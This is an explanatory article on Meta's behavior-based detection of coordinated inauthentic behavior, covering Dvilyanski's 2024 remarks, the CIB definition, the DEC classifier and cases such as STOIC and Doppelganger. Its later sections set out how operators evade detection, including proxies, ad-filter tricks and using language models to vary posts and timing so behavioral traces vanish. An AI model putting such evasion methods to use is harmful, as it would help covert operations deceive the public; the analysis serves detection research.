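# Mike Dvilyanski and Meta's behavior-based method for catching AI-assisted influence operations

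## Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's threat reports and what they count as a violation

Mike Dvilyanski, a security investigator, was head of threat investigations at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Meta's security work includes finding influence operations, which are organized efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. On 29 May 2024, days before the European Parliament elections and with a US presidential election due in November, he told reporters that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) might let these operations work faster or produce more, "but it hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them." Reuters reported the remark in *Meta identifies networks pushing deceptive content likely generated by AI*. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also quoted him as saying that Meta had not so far seen "a disruptive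 use of generative AI tooling by adversaries."

Both remarks cover only what Meta had seen by the spring of 2024, and neither gives a reason. David Agranovich, then Meta's policy director for threat disruption, did give one, crediting the industry's existing defenses, "including our focus on behavior rather than content." *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied the call, made the same argument in almost the same words. Dvilyanski is one of the report's five named authors, but neither news story quotes him making the argument. The report's claim also differs slightly from his. He spoke of detecting networks, while the five authors wrote that they had seen no new AI tactics that would impede Meta's ability to disrupt them.

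Dvilyanski's earlier public work was mostly about hackers. In 2021 he was Meta's head of cyber espionage investigations. *Taking Action Against Hackers in China* (Dvilyanski and Gleicher, 2021) described a group that targeted Uyghur activists, journalists and dissidents living abroad. Its operators posed on Facebook as students, reporters or fellow Uyghurs, won their targets' trust and then sent links to websites that infected phones with spyware. Meta took down the accounts, blocked the domains, warned the people it believed the group had targeted and shared technical clues with other companies. Dvilyanski and Agranovich published *Taking Action Against Hackers in Iran* in July 2021.

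The most telling of these early posts, *Taking Action Against the Surveillance-For-Hire Industry* (Agranovich and Dvilyanski, 2021), announced in December 2021 that Meta had banned seven businesses that spied on people in more than 100 countries for paying clients. Such firms often claim to target only criminals and terrorists. Agranovich and Dvilyanski replied that a platform has "no scalable way to discern the purpose or legitimacy" of the targeting, so Meta acts against the behavior regardless of who is behind it or who is targeted. The post is about spying rather than propaganda and doesn't mention AI, but it makes the behavior-first argument under Dvilyanski's own name two and a half years before the press call.

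He still had the espionage title in August 2022, when his name appeared on a general threat report, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022). His name is not on the report for the third quarter of 2023. The latest known document to call him head of threat investigations is *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024), from August 2024. Meta's reports from 2025 and 2026 list no authors, and when The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered a Meta briefing in 2026, the executive it quoted was Agranovich. No available source shows whether Dvilyanski still has the job.

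### The threat reports

Meta has published accounts of the operations it removes since September 2017. Meta's own list of them begins with posts on single takedowns, usually headed by the country of origin, and turns into monthly round-ups in early 2020. A quarterly format started as a pilot in April 2022 with Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*, and it was still in use when Dvilyanski spoke. In December 2025 Meta moved to two reports a year and added online fraud and the abuse of AI. The edition of March 2026, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), took in drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The August 2026 edition, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), has chapters on terrorist organizations and surveillance firms as well. (Its cover reads "second half," although most of the cases date from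 the first half of the year.)

Influence operations are the only area of this wider series in which Meta aims to report every network it disrupts. The other chapters present selected cases. By August 2026, the running total covered networks from 81 countries aimed at audiences in at least 135. Russia was the most frequent source, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. These counts include only networks that Meta caught and chose to attribute. They leave out any that Meta missed, which limits how much the series can prove about its ability to detect influence operations.

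### What the rule forbids

Meta calls the central violation coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues defined it as a joint attempt to sway public debate in pursuit of "a strategic goal," with fake accounts "central to the operation." The people involved work together and use the fake accounts to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. An investigator who applied this definition strictly would have to establish cooperation, a purpose connected to public debate, deception, and a central role for fake accounts.

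A year later, the May 2025 edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* used the same definition. The December 2025 edition instead defines CIB as networks of "Meta assets working together" to deceive people using "false identities," and the August 2026 report keeps that wording. "Assets" here means accounts, Groups and Pages (the public profiles that businesses, media outlets and causes run on Facebook).

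The definition no longer mentions a strategic goal or public debate. Read literally, the new sentence would cover a ring of romance scammers using invented names, which Meta in practice treats as fraud. It must therefore be a summary, and the rest of the policy specifies what kind of deception Meta means.

The change from "fake accounts" to "false identities" probably matters more. A Page that poses as a local newsroom has a false identity even if a real person runs it from a genuine account. In December 2025, Meta described two Russian operations in Africa that used local freelancers to run Pages disguised as local media. The freelancers seemed not to know whom they were working for. Meta does not say that these cases prompted the new wording. Its stated aims were to simplify the policy and to keep genuine communities, Pages and Groups online when an operation has targeted, managed or co-opted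 them without their involvement.

Through all these versions, Meta has said that it judges behavior, not content, and treats foreign and domestic operations the same way. For example, the August 2026 report covers an Iranian network that used 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts to pose as American activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. The network ran political meme accounts with about 79,400 followers. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, without success (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). A real graphic designer in Atlanta could have posted the same memes against Republicans without breaking Meta's rule.

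Several related kinds of conduct fall outside CIB. One is inauthentic behavior, or IB, Meta's term for artificial amplification. Franklin and colleagues explain in a footnote that CIB typically relies on deception about identity, while people engaged in IB mainly want content to spread further, make only superficial attempts at a false identity and do little to hide from Meta. Franklin's team removed small clusters of IB in France, Germany, Poland and Italy before the 2024 European elections. Tactics in Europe that spring included bulk likes, shares and comments that made domestic politicians look more popular than they were.

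Spam and CIB share some techniques. An Israeli network in the May 2024 report left comments, some of them probably AI-written, on unrelated posts. Franklin and colleagues associated this habit with both spammers and unsophisticated CIB. The network counted as CIB because the people running its 510 Facebook accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and worried citizens, but Meta linked the accounts to a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. A false claim that a real person makes under their own name falls under Meta's content standards instead. Using AI to make a post does not by itself violate the CIB rule.

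### Four cases near the boundary

A fake persona can violate Meta's rules even if it posts only true news. In August 2026, Meta reported two networks that it attributed to ANO Dialog, an organization with links to the Russian state. One promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and repeatedly boosted authentic news articles that suited its purpose. The other promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to Americans. Meta removed both networks because they used false identities to share the content.

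A lone persona has nobody to coordinate with, so it would fall under Meta's ordinary rules on fake accounts. Meta's definitions set no minimum size for a network. The smallest network in the August 2026 report targeted Hungary and had six Facebook accounts and four Pages. A network may have only one operator. Meta mentions just one person, a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, in connection with a network of 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts. The 2024 definition refers to people who "coordinate with one another," which would fit a single operator awkwardly, but the later definition depends on whether the assets work together.

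In the reverse case, a real person posts a deepfake, which is AI-made footage of someone doing or saying something they never did. The video deceives viewers about an event, but posting it is not CIB, however much damage it does, because the account does not hide who is posting. To act, Meta has to use its content rules or an AI label, which is a notice that AI made or altered the post.

Activists who paste a shared script under their own names are coordinated, sometimes tightly, and they too fall outside the definition because they are who they say they are. Their posts can nonetheless look like an operation from a distance. In the Bulgarian case Meta treated identical messages from different accounts within a very short time as a sign of scripting, and an enthusiastic letter-writing campaign could leave much the same trace. The false names make the difference. Franklin and colleagues reported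 a Croatian network of 104 Facebook accounts that praised the governing party, and traced it to individuals associated with the party's youth organization. Had those people left the same comments from their own profiles, they would have been ordinary party members campaigning. (Real people who gang up on someone can break other rules: the August 2022 report has separate headings for "brigading," in which a crowd swamps a target with hostile comments, and for mass reporting, in which it floods Meta with complaints to get the target removed.)

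The third case is harder to judge when money is involved. A writer who praises a foreign government under their own name, but hides that the government pays them to do it, misleads readers about something important. Neither published definition clearly covers this, because the writer's identity is real. The African freelancers broke the rule because they misrepresented what their Pages were.

An account that tells visitors that software writes its posts should be allowed, because it claims no false identity. An Instagram profile from the Armenian operation did claim one. Its bio introduced "Ani, 25," who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered honest opinions about Armenia. Meta judged that the persona was probably AI-generated, but an invented Ani with a stolen photograph and hand-written posts would have broken the same rule against false identities. It is less clear how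 the rule applies to a chatbot that discloses the software but hides its sponsor. If a ministry ran fifty of them under the name of a fictitious citizens' group, the group would be the false identity, and disclosing the AI would probably not prevent a violation.

### Criticism of the category

These cases are fairly easy to judge only because the facts are given in advance. In practice, Meta decides how much coordination is too much and which identities are false, largely using evidence that outsiders cannot see. Critics, including the legal scholar evelyn douek and the former Facebook data scientist Sophie Zhang, have called the category vague or its enforcement uneven.

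Meta's running totals cannot settle the charge of uneven enforcement, because they don't show how long each network ran or which leads nobody followed. The later definition is less vague in one respect. Its phrase "false identities" clearly covers a Page made to look like a local newsroom, whereas under a rule about fake accounts, people could dispute whether a Page counts as one. But the definition still sets no threshold for coordination, and it no longer includes the strategic goal, which was one of the few limits an outsider could have tried to check.

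Even when a violation is clear, a removal may not last. The researcher Marc Owen Jones spent three years with a colleague tracking a covert advertising campaign against Muslims, migrants and Qatar. Jones (2026) found that Meta took down the campaign's first network around mid-May 2024, about two weeks before Dvilyanski's press call. The advertising resumed under new names that November and was back at scale by October 2025 on Meta's platforms, YouTube and TikTok. Meta acknowledges in its August 2026 report that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

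## How Meta links fake accounts to one another

A fake account can look ordinary on its own, so to establish CIB, Meta has to look at several accounts together. Most of the evidence is in what connects them. Some of it is behavioral signals, which are patterns in what accounts do, such as when they post and whom they engage with. An investigator can read these patterns without judging the posts. The rest is technical signals, which are traces of the equipment and services behind an account, such as an internet address, a device, a web domain or a means of payment.

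### Traces along the kill chain

Meta's investigators arrange these signals along the online operations kill chain, a list of the steps in a malicious operation. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides the chain into ten phases: acquiring accounts and other assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating, testing the platform's defenses, evading detection, posting to nobody in particular, engaging chosen targets, breaking into other people's accounts, and trying to survive removal. Many operations skip some of these phases.

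The exercise is meant to find the earliest phase at which a defender could have stopped the operation. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine an operation that registers its accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them GAN photos (synthetic faces made with a generative adversarial network) and then spams links to state media. Many honest people use obscure email providers, but an investigator who has seen the provider and the photos together can search for that combination and may catch the next batch of accounts before they post anything. The framework includes only what investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, so it leaves out an operation's strategic goal.

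Many operators buy their accounts. Meta's August 2026 report describes a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, that got some of its profiles from account farms, businesses that produce accounts in bulk. Bulk production tends to leave technical evidence. In a fraud case from the same report, more than 500,000 accounts and Pages appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria. Payments also leave evidence. According to Meta's March 2026 report, a Chinese network whose Pages claimed to be the work of Taiwanese volunteers paid for its advertising partly in yuan and Hong Kong dollars, although Meta does not say whether the currencies helped expose it.

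Operators disguise their technical traces as well as their personas. The Iranian network that posed as American activists and designers connected only through hosting addresses or proxies (relays that hide where a connection comes from) in the United States and Canada. Another Iranian network, aimed at Africa, combined proxies with "clean" devices to minimize the infrastructure its accounts shared. These precautions work only if everyone follows them. In 2024 Franklin and colleagues reported a network of 1,326 Facebook accounts aimed at Moldova and Madagascar, whose operators used anonymizing browsers and proxies in Lithuania and Transnistria but made mistakes that let Meta link the separate clusters. Franklin's team did not say what the mistakes were and listed the network's origin as unknown.

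Coordination shows mainly in the timing of the accounts' activity. The small Russian network that targeted Hungary in 2026 kept dormant Pages in reserve, some of them created months earlier and filled with legitimate news, then renamed them simultaneously just before its campaign began. A Bangladeshi network of 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages posted on a schedule resembling office hours, between 07:00 and 21:00 GMT. It posted most heavily from 13:00 to 18:00 and noticeably less on Fridays, when the weekend starts in Bangladesh. The network run by a Ukrainian in Bulgaria had two groups of amplifiers. One posted web links directly to the Pages it was targeting, and the other posted identical messages almost simultaneously, which revealed that it was scripted.

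Influence operations often use their own fake accounts as an audience for their posts. An Iranian network of 294 Instagram and 8 Facebook accounts, which Meta analyzed in March 2026, had two tiers. "Creators" produced the original posts under personas with elaborate backstories, including an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist. Simpler "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on those posts. Franklin and colleagues found the same behavior in a Chinese network posing as Sikh activists, which got most of its engagement from its own fake accounts, and in the Croatian network, whose accounts befriended one another and liked one another's comments.

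Likes from other fake accounts make a persona look popular, but each like also links one fake account to another. Sometimes these links connect separate networks. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2023 describes 4,789 Facebook accounts from China that posed as Americans. In mid-2023, a few of them changed their names and photos to pose as Indians and began liking posts from a separate Chinese network that targeted India and Tibet.

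None of these patterns proves much alone, because friends also like one another's posts and volunteers also post after work. The evidence becomes strong when several independent signals appear together, for example when accounts that like one another's posts also share devices and changed their names on the same day.

The last phase of an operation begins once its accounts are removed. After Meta took down the Iranian creators and amplifiers, the operators quickly returned with hastily made accounts that did almost nothing but comment. Some began commenting on protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed inactive, probably in reserve. Automated systems removed some of the returning accounts and investigators removed the rest. Nimmo and Hutchins count an operation as new only if it changes most of its methods for acquiring and disguising assets. A network that returns with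 the same internet addresses and branding is still the old operation, and investigators can recognize it by the traces it left before.

### What the automated systems do

Most fake accounts never reach an investigator. Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to conference slides by Xu, Goossen and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *Deep Entity Classification*, describes DEC, a system that looks for abusive accounts that pass the first checks.

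DEC relies on the fact that the owner of a fake account can decide how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. Xu and colleagues distinguish direct features, such as an account's age, a group's size or a device's operating system, from "deep" features, which summarize the direct features of everything linked to the account. Deep features include the average age of an account's friends and statistics about other accounts that use the same device. They also include statistics about accounts registered from the same internet address, which help to expose accounts that a script has created in batches. The system usually follows connections two steps outward and samples up to 50 neighbors for each feature. It then computes averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which gives it more than 20,000 features per account.

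The 2021 version deliberately excluded direct features of the account it was classifying. An experimental spam detector that used such features relied so heavily on one of them, whether the account had posted a link, that it flagged almost everyone who posted links. Spammers could also have evaded it by printing the link on a photo.

Xu's team trained DEC in two stages. A neural network first learned from more than 30 million accounts flagged by user reports and simple rules, which were unreliable, and reduced the 20,000 features to 32 numbers. A second model then used those numbers to learn from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had judged individually.

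During a month of live use, abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts. Xu and colleagues estimated that without DEC the share would have been 5.2%, so the system cut it by about 27%. When reviewers checked samples of the accounts that DEC had flagged, they agreed at least 97% of the time. The team also measured how much DEC would find if it were tuned so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were truly abusive:

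| Accounts tested | Share of abusive accounts found |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all accounts | 98% |
| Accounts that had already passed earlier checks | 50% |

The second row matters more for influence operations. Half of the abusive accounts that had got past the first defenses also got past DEC. The tests covered fake, hijacked, spam and scam accounts in general, and Xu's team did not measure influence operations separately, so the 27% does not directly show how much CIB Meta catches. If a patient operator ran a dozen well-kept personas, they would probably be among the hard cases. DEC also has little data to use when an account has few connections.

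An operator might try to control the deep features by linking many fakes to one another. Xu and colleagues answer that a cluster cut off from real users looks suspicious, while a cluster that befriends real users brings in data the operator can't control. This argument is good for mass-produced fakes but weaker for the African freelancers described earlier, who ran their Pages from genuine accounts with genuine friends.

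According to Meta's December 2025 report, DEC is still at the core of its fake-account detection, which removes hundreds of millions of accounts every quarter. Meta now describes DEC as analyzing an account's own behavior, such as rapid friend requests, as well as its connections. Either the system has changed since 2021 or the newer description is imprecise.

### The STOIC network

Investigators have to connect the accounts that remain, work out what they are for and find out who runs them, because a classifier of single accounts does not do this. The Israeli network from the May 2024 report shows how the classifier and the investigators work together.

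On 14 February 2024, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that suspicious accounts on X were amplifying allegations against UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. Meta's investigators read the article, looked for matching activity on their own apps and found it. While they were still working, DFRLab published a second article, about a campaign spreading anti-Muslim material to Canadians. That campaign included some of the same Facebook and Instagram activity, and Franklin and colleagues confirmed that all the activity belonged to one operation.

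Meta's automated systems had disabled a large portion of the network's accounts before the investigation began. The operators kept adding replacements, probably from account farms, and the systems caught many of those too. But these removals did not stop the operation, and Meta started investigating the accounts as a network only after DFRLab had written about the activity on X.

Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group. Some of the accounts were fake, and others belonged to real people whose accounts the operators had compromised. The operators used North American proxies and posed as locals in the countries they targeted, mainly the United States and Canada. They promoted invented news outlets with names such as Nonagenda and Ufnews. They also appear to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam to make the content look popular. Such followers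 can look odd because people in Vietnam have no obvious reason to follow a campaign about Canadian values.

The accounts commented on the Pages of news organizations and public figures, including members of Congress, and added links to the operation's websites. Some of the comments were probably written by AI, and many were off topic. Real users often replied by calling them propaganda. Whether or not AI wrote them, the comments came from accounts with false identities and led to the same few websites.

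The investigators found links to STOIC, the Tel Aviv marketing firm, despite what Franklin's team called the campaign's relatively disciplined operational security (the precautions operators take to hide who and where they are). They did not publish what those links were. Meta banned the firm and sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The automated systems could not take that step and could only keep disabling any new accounts STOIC bought. By then the campaign had reached few people, with about 500 accounts following its Pages and about 2,000 following its Instagram accounts.

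### Content as a clue

Meta's phrase "behavior, not content" describes its grounds for removing a network and doesn't mean that investigators ignore the posts. For example, somebody has to read both a comment and the post above it to notice that they are unrelated.

The 4,789 Chinese accounts from 2023 criticized both American parties by pasting posts that real politicians, including Nancy Pelosi and Matt Gaetz, had written on X. Thousands of genuine supporters might have shared the same posts, so a rule against those words would have hit the supporters too. Meta concluded in the 2023 report that it cannot tell from content alone whether an account belongs to an influence operation. Some of the posts still contained "RT," the abbreviation for a repost on X, which makes no sense on Facebook and suggested that someone had copied the text without editing it. This was a clue in the content, but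 the violation was the accounts' use of false American identities.

Spelling can also be a clue. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates news websites, tried to get advertisements past Meta's filters by writing "U. kr. ai. n. e" for "Ukraine." Franklin and colleagues added this trick to the automated detection systems. An AI-made image can be a clue too, as the GAN photos are in Nimmo and Hutchins's example.

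The August 2026 report describes about 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that Meta believes somebody was storing for later use by scammers. The accounts had few connections and posted little or nothing, so ordinary classifiers had almost no behavior to measure. Meta found them partly through signals at registration and partly through their names, which a program seemed to have assembled in combinations that a native Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to use. This was a fraud case, but an influence operation could also buy such accounts, and the dormant Pages in Hungary followed much the same plan.

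By December 2025, Meta's investigators were also using language models to quickly summarize what a Page was about or how a scam worked, in networks ranging from ten accounts to hundreds of thousands. The summaries help investigators understand an operation's aims and choose where to look next. Some teams also use the models to filter large volumes of posts by meaning, which finds more than a keyword search does.

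Relying on content in this way could implicate people who share an operation's link simply because they agree with it. Franklin and colleagues warn that sharing or engaging with such links is not enough to attribute an account to a campaign without other evidence. This standard protects individual users when Meta decides which accounts to remove, but it does less to address where investigators choose to search. If they look hardest at posts that echo the Russian or Iranian government, they will find more deception there than among accounts whose views attract no suspicion, even if they apply the same rule to everyone.

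## Does AI-generated content make influence operations harder to catch?

Meta has maintained since 2022 that AI does little to help influence operations escape it. Its reports give the reasons piecemeal, but they amount to an argument in four steps:

1. AI-written posts are weak evidence of an operation, because genuine users post them too.
2. Operators leave traces before they post anything.
3. AI changes the posts and leaves those traces in place.
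4. A platform that looks for the traces can therefore still catch the operations.

The most doubtful claim is that AI leaves an operation's behavioral traces in place. That claim was safe when operators used AI only for profile pictures, but some now use it to run accounts.

### AI text is weak evidence of an operation

Many people outside covert networks post AI-made material. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2023, for example, mentions a Polish political party that reportedly used AI-made audio against its opponents.

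Treating AI-written text as a sign of an influence operation could flag far more genuine users than operators. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to influence operations, and that AI-written text appears on 90% of those accounts and 10% of the genuine ones. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 900 operators' accounts and 99,900 genuine ones. Only about 0.9% of the flagged accounts would belong to operators, because operators hold so few of the platform's accounts.

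Now suppose the platform also has a behavioral test that catches 80% of operators and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 800 operators and about 100 genuine users, so about 89% of its flags are right. The behavioral test is more accurate because the pattern it detects is 8,000 times as common among operators as among other users, while AI text is only 9 times as common. That 9-fold difference also shrinks as more ordinary people use AI. If half of the genuine accounts posted AI text, fewer than 0.2% of the text detector's flags would be right.

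AI content can still be a useful clue. According to the 2023 report, AI-made images have sometimes helped researchers, including Meta's own, find networks of fake accounts. In the example, if AI text and suspicious behavior are independent, a platform that required both would be right almost 99% of the time, but it would miss another 80 operators.

The same invented numbers expose a weakness in the case for behavioral detection. Suppose the operators learn to hide and the catch rate falls to 20%. About two thirds of the flags are still right, while 800 operators escape. If the number of operators then quadruples, the platform's results look just as they did at the start:

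| Invented case | Operators caught | Genuine users flagged | Flags that are right | Operators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI-text detector | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 100 |
| Behavioral test, 80% catch rate | 800 | 100 | 89% | 200 |
| Behavioral test, 20% catch rate | 200 | 100 | 67% | 800 |
| 20% catch rate, four times as many operators | 800 | 100 | 89% | 3,200 |

Someone who saw only the platform's removals could not tell the second row from the fourth. Nearly everything Meta has published about AI and influence operations covers operations it caught, so it cannot be used to tell what Meta missed.

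### Operators leave traces before they post

Meta argued in 2023 that an operation has to acquire, disguise and coordinate its accounts before it posts anything made with AI, and that each of these steps leaves signals. The kill chain is based on the same idea.

A Russian network from 2024 shows how early the signals can appear. Its operators pretended to support Ukraine while undermining it. They first created a Facebook Page for an invented group, the Ukrainian European Front. Meta's automated systems disabled the Page the same day, then disabled its replacement. The operators kept going, and by the time Meta removed the whole network, it had 43 Facebook accounts and 85 Pages with about 32,000 followers, some of them fake. Franklin and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that their investigation began only after journalists at Le Monde had contacted Meta about a small part of the activity.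 The early signals were enough to remove individual Pages, but someone still had to notice that the Pages belonged to a network.

"Early" detection can also mean different things. In its March 2026 report, Meta says it caught the Iranian network of creators and amplifiers in its infancy, before it could build an authentic audience, but about 41,000 accounts already followed the network's Instagram accounts. Meta judged that real users had hardly engaged with the posts, so many of those followers may have been fake or inattentive, but it did not publish a breakdown.

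### Meta's findings on AI, 2022 to 2026

The evidence that AI leaves behavioral traces in place comes mostly from Meta's own experience. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) report that more than two thirds of the CIB networks Meta removed that year had accounts with photos that were probably GAN-generated. They suspected that operators wanted to defeat reverse-image search, which outside investigators use to find stolen profile pictures. They wrote that the photos did not help operators evade Meta's enforcement, because Meta looks at a combination of behavioral signals. But this applies only to Meta's own investigators. The photos made work harder for outsiders, who provide some of Meta's leads.

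Franklin's team, which included Dvilyanski, described the gains from AI as "incremental" in its August 2024 report. One Russian network in that report filled invented news sites with what were probably AI summaries of real articles, under the names of made-up journalists. About 300 accounts followed its Pages.

Meta's December 2025 report found that many networks were at least testing AI, but that it had not brought a "step change" in their ability to evade detection. Nor, in Meta's view, had it made them more successful. One of the report's own cases fits that awkwardly. An Indian network used AI for profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments, and had about 102,100 followers on its Pages and 74,400 on Instagram when Meta removed it. (Follower counts can include bought accounts, so they are a poor measure of influence.)

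In March 2026, Meta described a network it attributed to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. The operators used AI to choose targets, to write in English and Urdu, and to make video interviews with journalists who did not exist. By August, Meta could identify some AI use in every network it had removed and chosen to describe, although two of the nine case summaries don't mention any.

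The most elaborate personas in Meta's August 2026 report belonged to the "International Burke Institute," a fake think tank run from Russia. Its analysts had AI-generated portraits and matching videos, and the operators planted research papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites. Only about 200 accounts followed its Pages. Meta still considered behavioral detection effective, but it now called the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite."

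Meta's tone has grown more cautious as AI use has spread. Meta has caught many networks that used AI content, so using it doesn't reliably hide an operation. But these cases can't show that Meta still catches the same share of operations as before.

### Who found the networks

Meta usually states what prompted an investigation, which allows a rough test of how much it detects unaided. These are the six new networks that Franklin and colleagues reported in May 2024:

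| Network | What started the investigation | Followers at removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Meta's earlier removal of spam-like activity | 3.4 million on Pages |
| China | Meta's own investigation | 2,700 on Pages; 1,300 Group members |
| Croatia | A public report by Gong, a Croatian NGO | 100 on Pages; 150 on Instagram |
| Iran | Meta's own investigation, helped by outside research | 900 on Pages; 1,400 Group members; 3,200 on Instagram |
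| Israel (STOIC) | DFRLab's reporting on X | 500 on Pages; 2,000 on Instagram |
| Unknown origin | Meta's own investigation | 20,000 on Pages |

Two of the six investigations began with information from outside Meta. So did two of the six in the August 2024 report, one prompted by Le Monde and the other by an FBI tip. If Meta had been working alone, a third of the new networks in the two reports might have lasted longer.

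The August 2026 report is less informative. Of its nine case studies, three credit Meta's own investigations, one credits OpenAI, and five give no source. The OpenAI case was the Burke Institute, and the Pakistani investigation also started with information from another company. These two operations were among the heaviest users of AI in Meta's reports, and Meta's behavioral signals didn't provide the first lead in either case. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially as Meta found the Indian network itself, but they are a reason to doubt that the method would have worked as well without outside leads.

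The Bangladeshi network is the clearest example of a campaign Meta caught late. Franklin's team wrote that it had found "many" of the campaigns early, which is reasonable for most of those in the table but hardly for one whose Pages had 3.4 million followers. The report mentions no AI in that case. A network can evidently grow large on Meta's platforms without AI, so a late catch is not by itself a sign that AI helped a network evade detection.

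Outsiders can't take this test much further. Goldstein (2024) points out in *Old Meets New in Online Influence* that independent researchers know little about how companies find networks or what their automated filters flag and miss. Tim Squirrell of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, similarly told ABC News that Meta's conclusions are hard to assess without raw data. One remedy is for outsiders to run their own manipulation tests. In one, NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, found that Facebook and TikTok resisted manipulation better than other platforms. It also criticized Meta for not publishing removal figures for Instagram equivalent to those for Facebook.

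### Doppelganger's advertisements

Researchers can better check how well Meta catches the Russian operation Doppelganger because it buys ads. Meta keeps a public library of ads, so researchers can count the Doppelganger ads that got through.

In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues described a "smash-and-grab" campaign with a very high detection rate. They said its accounts often ran a single ad before Meta blocked them. In August they added that Meta caught most of the ads before they ran or within hours of submission, and had removed more than 5,000 accounts and Pages since May.

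Outside counts look much worse for Meta. *No Embargo in Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024) studied the ad library for AI Forensics, a group that investigates platforms. Its online summary (AI Forensics, 2024) puts the reach of one pro-Russian campaign at more than 38 million users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The group's follow-up, *Meta Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns*, gives nearly 40 million accounts for France and Germany alone between August 2023 and March 2024. In the CNRS News interview *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks*, Bouchaud said that 3,826 Facebook Pages had taken part and that Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of them, by which time users had seen the messages at least 2.6 million times.

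The ads were still running when Dvilyanski spoke to reporters. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* counted at least 275 pro-Russian ads that Meta approved between 1 and 27 May 2024. None of the ads carried the disclaimer that Meta requires on political ads, and they reached 3,075,063 accounts, nearly half of them in Italy.

Screenshots leaked from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind Doppelganger, later made it possible to estimate how much Meta earned from the company's ads. *Influence by Design* (2025), which CheckFirst produced with Reset Tech and AI Forensics, combined 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool with more than 8,000 ads that researchers had already detected. It estimated that the company's ads drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least about $338,000 in the European Union after July 2023, when the EU sanctioned the company.

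Meta reports the share of attempts that it stops, while researchers see only the ads that run, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an operation submitted 80,000 ads and Meta blocked 90% of them (both figures are invented), 8,000 would still appear. The leaked figures work out to roughly 15 clicks per ad, which fits Meta's description of a crude campaign that submits large numbers of ads to get past its defenses. Together, the ads still reached tens of millions of accounts.

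Bouchaud's figure for Pages is harder to reconcile with Meta's account. If Meta had stopped most of the ads within hours, it would probably have acted against more than a fifth of the Pages that ran them. Meta may have improved between March 2024, when his data end, and August, when it described its success. In any case, a high detection rate did not mean that few people saw the ads.

AI played a small part. Doppelganger submitted the same text several times with different pictures of a wine glass, probably AI-generated, to try to get past image matching. Later in 2024, according to Goldstein, the operators kept resubmitting a blocked ad with a thicker line through its text each time. Such tricks make sense only against filters that examine the ad itself. Meta may remove networks for their behavior, but its ad screening depends partly on content, and AI makes it very easy to produce new variants.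 The wine-glass ad failed, however, and the outside counts provide no evidence that AI got the other ads through.

### When software also runs the accounts

Meta faced a more serious challenge in 2026, when it removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israel-based operation that probably worked for several clients. The operators had connected their accounts directly to an AI company's service, which produced comments automatically. In an arrangement they called "Mother-Child," clusters of automated accounts commented on posts by the main accounts, which posed as news outlets, religious organizations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Iran. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram.

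These comments suited the posts they appeared under, unlike many of STOIC's two years earlier, so mismatched comments were no longer a clue. But the "child" accounts still had to comment on the "mother" accounts' posts to be useful, and every comment linked the two. Meta found the network through its own investigation.

AI can remove the traces left by repetition and carelessness. A language model can reword a message for each account so no two posts match, delete a stray "RT", and choose names that sound natural to a native speaker. A program can also post at hours that suit a persona's supposed city and wait a random time before each comment. This would have hidden the Bangladeshi office schedule and the near-simultaneous posts in the Bulgarian case. AI can't as easily supply a clean device, an unconnected internet address or an anonymous means of payment.

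Timing and the choice of whom to befriend are behavioral signals, though, and once software makes these decisions, AI is generating the behavior as well as the posts. Focusing on behavior instead of content then no longer avoids what AI can fake, so Meta has to rely more on technical signals and on the links between accounts.

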